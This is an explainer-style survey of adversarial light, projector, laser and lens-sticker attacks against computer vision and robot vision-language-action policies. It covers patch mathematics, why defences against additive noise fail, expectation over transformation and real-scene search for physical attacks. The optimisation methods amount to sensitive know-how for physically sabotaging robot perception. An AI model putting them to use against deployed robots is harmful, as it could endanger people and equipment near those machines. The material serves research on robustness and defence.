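# Adversarial light and occlusion patches against robot vision

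## What are light patches and occlusion patches?

Light patches and occlusion patches can make a robot's vision fail by changing what reaches its camera. A light patch is a region of the image whose brightness or colour changes as a lamp, laser, projector or shadow would change it. An occlusion patch is a region where something on the lens or in the scene blocks the camera's view. Neither requires access to the robot's software. Researchers study both as adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a trained model give wrong outputs.

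*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) reports tests of a small robot arm at a table, whose task was to put a red ball in a black bin. Under ordinary laboratory light, the arm succeeded in about two out of three trials. With a coloured lamp switched on beside the table, outside the camera's view, it failed all 40 trials, although nobody had touched the ball, the camera or the software.

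### From the lamp to the motor command

Light from the lamp falls on the ball, the table and the gripper, and how much each surface reflects depends on its colour and the lamp's. Under red light, a red ball looks bright and a blue one nearly black. An attacker who wants a particular result has to allow for this. In *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) used a projector to change how real objects look to an image classifier, and had to model both the projector's nonlinear response and the way reflectance varies across the scene. Standard attacks, which lack this calibration, fail in this setting.

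The reflected light then passes through the lens to the sensor. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages inside the camera: a transducer turns the light into an electrical signal, circuits clean, amplify and digitise it, and an image signal processor corrects the result. The later stages limit what an attacker can do. *VIPA* (2026), a method for designing projector attacks that work from several viewpoints, models two of these stages, tone mapping and clamping. Tone mapping converts light intensity into pixel values, and clamping cuts off values outside the range a pixel can hold. Once part of the table reaches the top of that range, its texture no longer shows in the image and adding more light there has no effect.

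A camera with automatic exposure collects less light when the scene becomes brighter, and automatic white balance rescales the colours to cancel a tint. A spotlight on one corner of the table can therefore darken the opposite corner in the image and shift the colours of objects outside its beam. Watanabe and colleagues left both functions on in their physical trials to match how cameras adapt in practice.

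A model computes the robot's next movements from the finished image. The arm at the table runs a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs actions. VLA models are one kind of visuomotor policy, a learned controller that maps camera images, often together with joint positions, to robot actions. In a typical VLA model, encoders turn the image and the instruction into numbers, a language model combines them, and a decoder converts the result into motion. Many policies compute a sequence of movements from one observation, so a misleading image can steer the arm for a while before a new one corrects it. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), for example, designs its attack against a policy that produces 32 movements at a time.

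After a robot arm makes a mistake, the next image may not correct it, because the arm is already in the wrong place. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, describe the robot as a closed loop in which each action changes the next observation, so a small error at one step can grow over a long task. A program that labels photographs has no such loop, because a mistake on one picture does not change the next.

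### Where an attacker can act

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) sorts physical attacks by whether the attacker modifies the object, the camera, or the space between them. For robots, it helps to split the camera category into lens and sensor, because attacking each requires a different kind of access.

An attacker can alter the scene itself by placing something in it, such as stickers on a stop sign or a printed sheet on a workbench. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed square standing in a robot arm's workspace made most attempts at a task fail. A patch does not have to cover the object it affects. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a patch that can make an object detector miss every object in view, including those far from the patch,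 although its influence weakens with distance.

Between the scene and the camera, the attacker uses light from a lamp, projector or laser. The light leaves nothing on the object, and people tend to mistake it for a normal feature of the room. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which even common natural light spots threatened a model's performance, with no attacker involved.

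A mark on the lens appears in every image, whatever the robot is looking at, but the attacker needs physical access to the robot to put it there. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) used a nearly transparent sticker with a few coloured dots, and described theirs as the first attack to interfere with the optical path without changing the object.

Attacks at the sensor interfere with the conversion of light into data. Lu and colleagues cover several of these. A laser can saturate the sensor, and a flickering laser can add coloured stripes to the image because the sensor reads out line by line. Electromagnetic interference can corrupt the image on its way to the processor. Ultrasound can disturb the motion sensor used to steady the picture, causing the camera to blur a still scene.

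Surveys classify these attacks differently. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, define the physical attacker as someone who controls only the system's surroundings, not its sensors or data. Read strictly, that definition excludes the laser in the sensor and makes the lens sticker a doubtful case. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) likewise separates changes to the environment from signals injected at the camera. Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the first part of the system that becomes untrustworthy. They assign malicious text on a sign to the environment, because the camera records it correctly and the error is in obeying it. They count manipulated light as an attack on perception, even if the lamp is metres from the robot. The spotlight beside the table therefore changes category from one survey to the next.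 There is less dispute about the access an attacker needs, which is a place in the room, a line of sight, or physical access to the camera.

### What the terms cover

*State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives three conditions for an adversarial example: the model classifies the original image correctly, it misclassifies the altered image, and a person classifies both correctly. Some attacks on robots fail the last condition. For example, a laser that whites out the whole image would also prevent a human operator from recognizing anything in it, so the attack is closer to blocking the camera than to fooling the model.

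An additive perturbation is a small change to every pixel of an image, usually by no more than a fixed amount. In the standard example, faint noise is added to a whole photograph of a stop sign. The picture looks the same to a person, but the model classifies it as a speed limit sign. The attacker has to edit the digital image to apply such noise.

An adversarial patch changes only a bounded region, with no limit on how strong the change can be there. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) traces trained patches to 2017 work by Brown and colleagues, who made a small piece of paper that led a classifier to label the objects next to it as a toaster. Anyone can see this kind of patch. It works because its content was optimised against a model.

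The projected patterns of Gnanasambandam and colleagues are an example of a light patch, since they change the appearance of a real object without anyone touching it. The lens sticker of Li and colleagues is an example of an occlusion patch. Its dots made a classifier mistake a computer keyboard for a mouse from most viewpoints. The dots are opaque, but they sit too close to the lens to be in focus, so each appears in the image as a translucent blur. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) mentions a related lens patch that made a detector miss stop signs while it still identified other objects.

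Researchers use these terms loosely. The lens sticker occludes only in part, because light from the scene still comes through and mixes with the colour of the dot. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) describes rectangular occlusion attacks, but these are adversarial patches, because the attacker can choose the content of the rectangle freely. In *SAAM* (2023), a study of attacks on depth estimation, occlusion means that something covers part of the attacker's own patch. Wei and colleagues list shadows with projectors and lasers, although a shadow takes light away, and they group lens stickers with stickers on vehicles. The word "patch" is also imprecise for light, because most lamps produce a softer edge than the word suggests, and with automatic exposure on, the change may have no edge at all.

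A more serious ambiguity is that the same name can refer to a thing in the room or to a block of pixels. A researcher can shine a lamp on a table or brighten a region of a stored image. The second is an image-space patch, which simulates the physical attack. Many published results rely on it because it takes few resources and is easy to repeat. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, identify the two steps it skips: manufacturing the pattern and recording it again with a camera under whatever conditions are present.

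Wu and colleagues call their stickers "physically realizable" but simulate them on digital images, which they acknowledge gives the attacker somewhat more power than a real sticker would. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* reports success rates of about 89% and 95% for patches covering a tenth of the image, but these patches were also never printed. For their laser and projector attacks, Lu and colleagues record the pattern that a real light source leaves in a camera, add it to images from a simulator, and then check the outcome on a real robot arm. The recorded pattern is realistic, but simply adding it to an image cannot reproduce how automatic exposure would have changed the rest of the picture.

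### Threat models, victims and measures

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can do and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each change to the image would move the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients. "Grey-box" has no settled meaning. Wei and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the model's structure but not its parameters, while Guesmi and colleagues use it for an attacker who designs the attack on one model and uses it against another.

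The term "black-box" also covers a wide range of attackers. The attacker in *Phantom Menace* does not know which type of sensor the robot has. Watanabe and colleagues also assume a black-box attacker, but theirs can try hundreds of lamp settings in simulation and observe how badly the robot does under each, which is a considerable advantage over an attacker who cannot test beforehand. Once the lamp is in place, its settings stay fixed. Attackers appear to benefit from knowing more. In *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024), an early evaluation of physical attacks on VLA models, patches became clearly more effective as the attacker's knowledge increased.

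A targeted attack is meant to cause one particular error, such as classifying a keyboard as a mouse, while an untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error. Targeted attacks are harder, so the success rates of the two are not directly comparable.

The attacks in these experiments target three kinds of model. Recognition models name what is in an image, and detectors also mark where it is. Depth models predict distances, and monocular ones do so from a single image. Attacks on monocular models aim to make the predicted distance wrong, and *SAAM* found that a patch could still distort the predicted depth when only part of the patch was visible. Visuomotor policies turn an image directly into an action, without an intermediate label or distance map that an engineer could inspect.

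Studies of recognition usually report the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal is met. That goal differs between papers, so the rate means little without it. Studies of depth models often report the average error in distance. For robots, the plainest measure is the task success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task, compared with the rate for the same robot without an attack. On one of the two tasks in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, the arm succeeded in 58% of 50 trials with no patch and in 8% with one. Reporting this as a 92% attack success rate would overstate the patch's effect, because the arm failed 42% of trials without a patch.

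Trajectory error measures how far the robot's path under attack strays from its path in a normal run. Watanabe and colleagues calculate it only for episodes that the robot completes normally but fails under the lamp, so it measures how bad the failures are but not how common they are. They also test spotlights with random settings. Only a random control like this, a patch or light that nobody has optimised, can show whether a robot failed because of the attacker's design or because any strange light would have made it fail.

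### A short history

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2014 as faint noise on digital images. Kurakin and colleagues soon found that such images could still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. Between 2016 and 2018 other groups made adversarial objects: patterned spectacle frames against face recognition, the toaster patch, and stickers on stop signs. The lens sticker followed in 2019. The light attacks that Wei and colleagues list begin in 2020 with projections onto faces and continue with projectors, laser beams and, in 2022, shadows. Nearly all of them target classifiers and traffic sign detectors. Robot policies became a target once VLA models were available to test. *Manipulation Facing Threats* tried patches on them in 2024, and *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* placed a small colourful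 patch in the camera's view and defined the attacker's goals in terms of the robot's movements instead of image labels. Sensor attacks on a real arm came in 2025, and the optimised spotlight in 2026. Robot arms often carry a second camera on the wrist, so *One Patch, Many Policies*, also in 2026, designed a single physical patch for both views.

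## How do they differ from additive noise?

Most early research on defending image models dealt with additive noise. Whether those defences also protect a robot against a patch or a lamp depends on how similar these attacks are to additive noise. The simplest way to compare them is to write each one as an operation on the image.

### The four models

Let x stand for the image, a list of values between 0 and 1 with three values (red, green and blue) for each pixel, and let x' stand for the image after the attack. Additive noise has the form

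x' = x + δ, with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

A common choice of ε is 8/255. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, so this allows a change of up to eight steps.

A patch has the form

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p.

Here p is the patch's content, m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The patch replaces the original image inside the mask and leaves the rest unchanged. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, use this form for a set of ready-made patches that they tested on 127 models. Wu and colleagues instead add a perturbation inside the mask, which is equivalent if the perturbation can span the full range of brightness.

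A mark on the lens has nearly the same form, with a soft mask:

x' = (1 − α) ⊙ x + α ⊙ γ.

The dot has colour γ, and its opacity at each pixel is α. Li and colleagues model the opacity as α = α_max · exp(−d^β), where d is the squared distance from the dot's centre divided by its squared radius, and β sets how sharp the edge is. Because α stays below 1, the dot moves each pixel only part of the way towards its own colour, so a red dot barely changes the image of a red wall.

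Light follows different arithmetic. In simplified form,

x' = clip(r ⊙ (a + l)),

where r is the share of light that each surface reflects, a is the light already in the room, l is the attacker's light, and clip replaces anything above 1 with 1. Gnanasambandam and colleagues use a fuller version for their projector: g = V·M(f) + b at each pixel. The projector receives the value f, M is its nonlinear response, and b is the contribution of the background light. V is a 3 × 3 matrix that mixes the colours, since a projector's green light also registers in the camera's red and blue channels. It differs from pixel to pixel because the surfaces do. This detail matters in practice. When they tried to make a classifier mistake a book for 15 other things, the full model succeeded for 10 of them, while a method with a single colour correction for the whole image succeeded for 3.

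### What light can do to a pixel

With the camera's settings fixed, a lamp can only add brightness, in proportion to the surface's reflectance r. A shadow blocks part of the existing light a, so it lowers brightness, also in proportion to r. With additive noise, an attacker can brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour, which a lamp cannot do.

A projector can partly get round this. Gnanasambandam and colleagues first cover the object with uniform grey light and use the result as their starting image. The attack pattern can then dim some places and brighten others relative to the grey, although it can never make a surface darker than it would be under the room light alone. *VIPA* also starts from a grey pattern. A projected pattern must also stay between the projector's darkest and brightest output. When Gnanasambandam and colleagues dropped that constraint, their optimisation produced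 colours that the projector could not display. How well the attack works within these limits depends on the object. Of their 64 attempts to force a particular wrong label, 31 worked, including all 16 on a cardigan but only 3 of 16 on a teddy bear. They attribute this to the optics rather than the optimisation.

Clipping also limits light by destroying information. Suppose two neighbouring surfaces reflect 60% and 80% of the light, and their pixels read 0.6 and 0.8. A lamp that doubles the light should raise them to 1.2 and 1.6, but the sensor records 1, its maximum, for both. Software can't restore the lost edge between them, because many other pairs of surfaces would have given the same readings. A shadow that removes 90% of the light leaves 0.06 and 0.08, or about 15 and 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. The edge is still there, and software could rescale the values, with some loss to sensor noise.

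Clipping helps an attacker blind the camera but hinders attacks that need a precise pattern. When Gnanasambandam and colleagues projected a pattern onto a metal stop sign, the attack kept working as they changed the camera's sensitivity, until the highest setting saturated many of the pixels. They suggest lighting important features close to saturation as a defence, though a robot would then lose some of the detail it needs.

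### A worked comparison

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Noise that changes each value by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squares) of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels, the size Pintor and colleagues used, covers 5% of the image and holds 7,500 values. If it changes each value by 0.5, its length is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43.3.

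The table also includes two other cases. One is a blurred dot on the lens with a radius of 40 pixels and a peak opacity of 30%, whose colour differs from the scene by 0.5 in each channel. The other is a brightness increase of 0.1 across the whole picture. For the dot, the count includes only values that change by at least one brightness step.

| Change to the image | Values altered | Largest change to one value | Sum of the changes | Euclidean length |
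|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 8/255 everywhere | 150,528 | 0.031 | 4,722 | 12.2 |
| 50 × 50 patch | 7,500 | 0.5 | 3,750 | 43.3 |
| One blurred lens dot | about 55,000 | 0.15 | about 2,260 | about 13 |
| Whole image brighter by 0.1 | 150,528 | 0.1 | 15,053 | 38.8 |

The patch changes each pixel it covers by about 16 times the noise bound, and the L2 norm of its changes is about three and a half times that of the noise. But the sum of its absolute changes is smaller than the noise's.

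A linear classifier shows why the total size of the pixel changes matters. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose all the weights are the same size but some are positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the signs can push every value in the harmful direction, which shifts the score in proportion to the total size of the changes. By this measure, the noise and the patch are about equally powerful, though the noise makes many tiny changes and the patch makes a few large ones. If the weights differ in size, the attacker can place the patch where they are largest.

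The brighter image has by far the biggest sum, but it shifts every value in the same direction, so the positive and negative weights largely cancel. Gnanasambandam and colleagues similarly remark that most classifiers cope with a uniform brightness offset. Neural networks are not linear, so the calculation is only a rough guide to them, but it shows that the length of a change is a poor measure of the harm it does.

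### Finding an attack

An attacker who adds noise to this image chooses 150,528 numbers, while one who uses the patch chooses 7,500 and the patch's position. The sticker of Li and colleagues involves about thirty choices, because it has at most ten dots, each with two coordinates and one of ten colours. A lamp may involve only a handful of choices. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes an attack that searches only over the means and spreads of the light's colours, and the spotlight of Watanabe and colleagues has six parameters. Projectors fall in between, since they can show a detailed pattern but the optics blur and distort it.

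With white-box access, one gradient calculation gives a useful direction for every pixel value at once, which works for noise and for the content of a patch. Gradients work badly for position because they show only the effect of moving a dot slightly, not whether a much better spot lies on the other side of the image. Li and colleagues therefore test positions and colours one dot at a time and use gradients only for the final adjustments. For light, the gradient has to pass through the projector, the surfaces and the camera before it reaches the attacker's settings. *SPAA* (2020), a projector attack, handles this by training a network to predict what the camera will record.

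A black-box attacker who estimated the gradient one value at a time would need 150,528 trials for noise and six for a lamp with six parameters. Better methods narrow the gap, but black-box search is still clearly easier with light. However, a few parameters can produce only a small range of images. *SPAA* mentions an earlier gradient-free attack that altered a single projector pixel and had a low success rate once image resolution increased.

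The bound ε is mainly meant to keep noise invisible, but physical attackers generally have to give up invisibility. Wu and colleagues try to avoid suspicion instead, since a few stickers on a stop sign look like vandalism, whereas a poster over the whole sign would alarm people. Gnanasambandam and colleagues conclude that their projection could not go unnoticed, because it has to be strong enough to survive the losses in the optics.

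Attackers often build an attack on one model and use it on another, but the evidence that this works for patches is mixed. Pintor and colleagues optimised ten patches on three older classifiers, each patch aimed at one wrong label. The patches produced the intended label for 26%, 43% and 61% of images on those models, but only 9%, 2% and 11% on three ordinary models not used in the optimisation. Accuracy on the unseen models still fell by 20 to 28 percentage points, so the patches disrupted them fairly well but were poor at producing the intended label. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *FACESEC* that, for black-box attacks on face recognition, knowing the model's architecture helps the attacker much more than knowing its training data.

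Noise also transfers between models, and defences can make it transfer better. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studied 36 models and reports that noise computed on adversarially trained models fools other models more often than noise computed on ordinary ones. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) uses this effect in patches against robot policies. Light attacks might transfer better than patches, because a lamp has too few parameters to exploit the fine detail of one model's weights. This is a guess, and checking it would require testing the same lamp settings on many models.

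### Do defences against noise stop patches?

Wu and colleagues tested this directly in 2019 with two defences that had worked against additive noise. The first, adversarial training, uses an attack called projected gradient descent to change each training image in small steps that raise the model's error, keeping the total change within the bound ε. The model learns to label the altered images correctly. A "curriculum" version starts with a small ε and doubles it in stages. The second defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and uses the model's most common answer.

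They tested these defences against three physical attacks, all simulated on digital images: patterned spectacle frames that covered 6.5% of a face image, stickers on stop signs, and square adversarial patches of various sizes. The table gives the share of images that each model still classified correctly. The adversarially trained model is always the curriculum version with a final bound of 16/255, but the smoothing strength varies by task.

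| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, noise up to 8/255 | 0% | 73.6% | – |
| Faces, noise of length 3 | 3.2% | – | 83.0% |
| Faces, patch over 5% of the image | 80.7% | 48.3% | 62.0% |
| Faces, patch over 10% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 36.3% |
| Faces, patch over 20% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 24.7% |
| Traffic signs, noise up to 8/255 | 24.7% | 86.8% | – |
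| Traffic signs, noise of length 1 | 25.8% | – | 76.1% |
| Traffic signs, patch over 10% | 58.6% | 70.2% | 68.2% |
| Traffic signs, patch over 20% | 33.1% | 51.1% | 48.8% |
| Stop signs, stickers | 25% | 42.5% | 62.5% |

In face recognition, the defences did well against the noise they were built for but badly against patches. With a patch over 5% of the image, all eight adversarially trained models that Wu and colleagues tried did worse than the model with no defence. The spectacle frames gave a similar result. The best adversarially trained models fell below 40% accuracy under a strong attack. They also recognised fewer than 70% of untouched faces, against 98.9% for the undefended model. Smoothing fell below 20% accuracy even under fairly weak attacks.

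Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Learning to resist bounded noise might be too hard, or bounded noise might be the wrong model of a physical attack. They settled on the second because the trained models resisted noise well.

On traffic signs, however, the noise defences helped against every size of patch, by around 10 percentage points for a patch covering 10% of the image and by 16 to 18 points for one covering 20%. The exact figures deserve caution because the sign images measure only 32 × 32 pixels and the sticker test used only 40 stop signs. Still, the paper's phrase "limited effectiveness" describes the results better than a claim that robustness to noise never carries over to patches.

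The rectangular occlusion attack is a proposed replacement for the noise model. The attacker places one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with the most damaging content. The attack is untargeted because a defender cannot know which error an attacker wants. Testing every content at every position would take too long, so the method first slides a plain grey rectangle over the image to find the position that raises the vision model's error most, then optimises the content there. A faster version uses gradients to shortlist promising positions. Real stickers and spectacle frames are not single rectangles, but they also cover a small connected area and give the attacker a free choice of content and some choice of position.

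Training on these rectangles raised accuracy against the stop sign stickers to 90.5%. Under additive noise with a bound of 8/255, the same kind of training left accuracy on faces at 0% but raised accuracy on traffic signs from 24.7% to between 39% and 47%. Wu and colleagues call the method "largely unhelpful" against noise, which fits the face results but slightly understates the improvement on signs.

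### Why a guarantee against noise does not cover a patch

Some defences come with a proof that, for a given image x, the model gives the same answer for every image within a certain distance of x. This set of images is often called an ε-ball around x. The proof does not cover images outside the ball, where the model may be right or wrong.

If the guarantee limits each value's change to 8/255, a patch falls outside as soon as it changes one value by more than that, however small the patch is. If the guarantee limits the Euclidean length, the patch's total length decides. For randomised smoothing, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give the guaranteed length as

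R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the random noise, p is the probability that the model gives its most common answer on a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Their own method reports gains on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The patch in the worked example has a length of 43.3. To fit within a radius of 1.5, it could change its values by only about 0.017 each, or four brightness steps, and a patch that faint would be almost invisible.

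Making the ball large enough to hold the patch is impractical. A defender must estimate p by sampling. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 3.2σ. A radius of 43.3 would then require a σ of about 13.5, and noise that strong would hide an image whose values run from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues also point out that raising σ tends to reduce accuracy at small radii. Taking more samples helps very little because Φ⁻¹ grows slowly, and *LipNeXt* (2026) already calls the thousands to tens of thousands of model runs per image prohibitive.

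The uniformly brightened image in the table, with a length of 38.8, also lies far outside any such ball, but most classifiers handle it well. So being outside the ball does not mean that an attack will succeed. A guarantee against patches needs a proof that covers anything the patch could contain. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) describes its defence as the first of this kind.

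### Later evidence

Pintor and colleagues provide the broadest later check. Three of the models they examined in detail had been adversarially trained against noise. The patches lowered their accuracy from 62.5% to 49.5%, from 64.1% to 48.6%, and from 53.5% to 38.5%. These losses of 13 to 16 points are substantial, though smaller than the 20 to 28 points that the ordinary models lost. The patches produced the attacker's chosen label on the adversarially trained models at most 0.5% of the time.

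That last result probably overstates how well the defence works. Pintor and colleagues made the patches on ordinary models and then transferred them, whereas Wu and colleagues attacked each defended model directly. A patch optimised against an adversarially trained model might well succeed more often, and Pintor and colleagues describe their benchmark as a first approximation. The models that held up best had no adversarial training. One of them, trained on a much larger set of images, fell only from 83.8% to 77.4%.

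Other studies also find that robustness to one type of change may not carry over to another. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that a model trained to resist noise limited by one measure of size can be fragile to noise limited by another. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training against one type of change sometimes made a model weaker against a different type. For physical attacks, Tong and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the rectangular occlusion attack, report that models trained on its rectangles fail against patterned face masks.

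The closest evidence comes from *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020), which tested natural changes, such as occlusion and elastic distortion, that were not optimised against the model. Adversarial training against noise further lowered performance on these changes, but training on the changes improved resistance to adversarial noise. None of the paper's tests used a lamp or a shadow.

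## What makes an attack physically realisable, and why does that matter for robots?

The formulas in the previous section describe what an attack does to an image, but not whether anyone could produce that image by changing the room. An attack is physically realisable if an attacker can carry it out through the scene, the light or the camera's optics, without editing the digital image. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of physical attacks, write the image that reaches the model as

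x' = x + R(M(δ), c).

Here δ is the pattern the attacker computed. M is the process that physically produces it, such as printing or projection, and R is the process of recording the result with a camera under conditions c. Both processes lose detail, and the conditions keep changing. Experiments differ in how much of this chain they include, so their results support different conclusions.

### Four grades of evidence

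| Experiment | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into stored images | The model has a weakness that the pattern exploits | Whether the pattern survives manufacture and the camera, and what a robot would do next |
| Patch or lamp rendered in a simulator | The effect over many viewpoints and complete tasks | Whether the simulated surfaces, light and camera resemble real ones |
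| Real pattern recorded by a camera, then overlaid on images | The effect of a pattern that a real device can produce | How the light would look on other surfaces and how the camera would adjust to it |
| Trial on hardware | The attack works on that machine in that place | Whether it works elsewhere, and how reliably if the trials are few |

A patch pasted digitally into an image keeps its exact colours and is not blurred by a camera. A pattern that fails under these ideal conditions is unlikely to do better when printed, so digital tests are useful for ruling attacks out.

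A simulator lets the robot's actions change the next image, but it includes only the effects that somebody programmed. Drenkow, Lennon and colleagues, in *Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk Than Static Attacks?*, rendered patches at distances from 2 to 20 metres, though they caution that "metres" is only a convenient name for the rendering software's units. In their first experiment the patch always faced the camera squarely, so it did not test patches seen from the side.

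An overlay starts from a recording of light that a real device produced, but the recording also includes the colour of the surface the light fell on. A red spot recorded on a white wall would look wrong when overlaid on a blue block.

Hardware trials avoid these problems but are slow, so studies usually include few of them. The arm that Watanabe and colleagues tested failed all 40 trials under the optimised lamp. Its true success rate under that lamp is therefore very probably below about 7%, but this estimate applies only to that arm, task and room.

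These grades describe how realistic the image is, not whether the experiment included the rest of the robot. A researcher can photograph a real printed patch and run the photographs through a classifier without any robot moving, or test a simulated patch on a complete control system.

### Between the file and the camera

Robots often see a patch from an angle, which makes its pattern look narrower. The brightness of projected light also depends on viewpoint when the surface is glossy, because glossy surfaces reflect most strongly in one direction. Two cameras can therefore record different brightnesses at the same spot.

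A patch loses detail in the camera image as it gets farther away. In a 224-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a patch half a metre across spans about 48 pixels at 2 metres but only 5 at 20 metres, so about a hundredth as many pixels capture its pattern.

Printers can't reproduce every colour that a file can store, and black ink still reflects some light. Wang and colleagues add that the printer's resolution and the paper's surface affect how much of the pattern the print preserves. The same file can also print in slightly different colours from one copy to the next.

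Bright ambient light weakens a lamp attack more than a printed patch. A typical office has about 500 lux of light, and direct sun can exceed 50,000. A lamp that adds 500 lux doubles the light in the office but adds at most 1% in sun that bright. A printed patch brightens with its surroundings, so it keeps most of its contrast in both places.

Automatic exposure also lets a lamp change parts of the image outside its beam. If the lamp raises the image's average brightness from 0.4 to 0.5 and the camera reduces its exposure by a fifth to compensate, the brightness of a wall outside the beam drops from 0.4 to 0.32.

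A second camera on a robot's wrist moves during the task and sees the same object at a different size and angle. An attack has to work in both views or be strong enough in one to outweigh the correct image from the other.

### Expectation over transformation

These obstacles defeated many early attacks. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that some researchers had concluded physical attacks were infeasible and should not count as a threat. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced the main answer, expectation over transformation (EOT), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. EOT optimises one pattern over many possible views of it instead of over a single image.

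The attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations, such as rotations, distances and lighting changes. EOT then looks for the pattern x' that maximises

E[ log P(y* | t(x')) − λ · d(t(x'), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T.

E is the average over the transformations t, and P(y* | t(x')) is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label y* given the transformed pattern. The second term penalises visible change. In it, d measures how different the altered and original objects look after the same transformation, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Athalye and colleagues measured d in a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people perceive.

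Nobody can calculate the average over every possible view, so the method estimates it by sampling. At each step it draws some transformations at random, applies them to the current pattern and runs the results through the model. It then computes how each value in the pattern should change to raise the average score, adjusts the pattern slightly in that direction, and repeats with new transformations.

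The gradient has to pass through the transformation as well as the model. For a solid object, the transformation is a 3D rendering. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

Averaging the logarithm of the probability favours patterns that work from every viewpoint. Suppose one pattern gives the chosen label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.5 from both. The average probability is 0.5 for each pattern, but the average logarithm is about −2.3 for the first and −0.7 for the second, so EOT selects the second.

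Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 flat images, and the classifier gave the chosen label for an average of 96.4% of random transformations. For 200 combinations of simulated object and label, the average was 83.4%. They then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be labelled a rifle and a baseball designed to be labelled an espresso, and photographed each 100 times. The classifier gave the chosen label in 82% of the turtle photographs and 59% of the baseball photographs. It always classified unaltered prints correctly. Two objects are a small sample, but they are enough to refute the claim that changing the viewpoint always defeats an attack.

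Their optimisation allowed for camera noise, changes in lighting and, because the printer's colours varied, colour errors in each channel. They acknowledge that such a distribution only approximates reality. If T leaves out an effect that matters, such as automatic exposure, the method does not protect the pattern against it. But a wider range of transformations generally requires a more visible change.

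An attack's success can also vary with distance, which matters for a moving robot but doesn't show up in an average. Drenkow and colleagues applied the same idea to a camera approaching a patch. A single patch succeeded 40% of the time on average across the approach and 15 target labels, with averages for individual labels ranging from 11% to 61%. It worked better close up. The overall average rose to 51% when the patch changed as the camera approached, using a separate pattern for each of 12 distance intervals. A changing patch like this could be shown on a screen but not printed on paper.

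### Searching in the real scene

An attacker can test candidate patterns in the real room with a real camera instead of modelling both. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) used this method to mislead a depth model with projected light in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*. The projector displays a candidate pattern, the camera photographs the scene, and the model's output on the photograph determines the candidate's score. An evolution strategy draws a group of candidates from a probability distribution, ranks them by score, and shifts the distribution towards the best before drawing the next group.

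This search doesn't use gradients, so the attacker needs only the model's outputs, not its weights. It also needs no formula for reflectance, lens blur or exposure, because every photograph includes their effects. The winning pattern has already been tested with the real projector and camera, so it has the highest grade of evidence, but only for that scene.

Searching for a pattern with a real projector and camera is slow. *CAPAA* (2025), which designs projector attacks to work across classifiers and camera positions, keeps both devices out of the search because using them is highly inefficient, even without gradients. *SPAA* replaces them with its trained network and needs the real scene again only to project the finished pattern. *VIPA* learns a 3D model of the scene from photographs taken at several positions. This model separates the shape and material of the surfaces from the light falling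 on them, so the search can test a pattern from many viewpoints without projecting it each time. These substitutes are faster, but the simulated camera may not match the real one.

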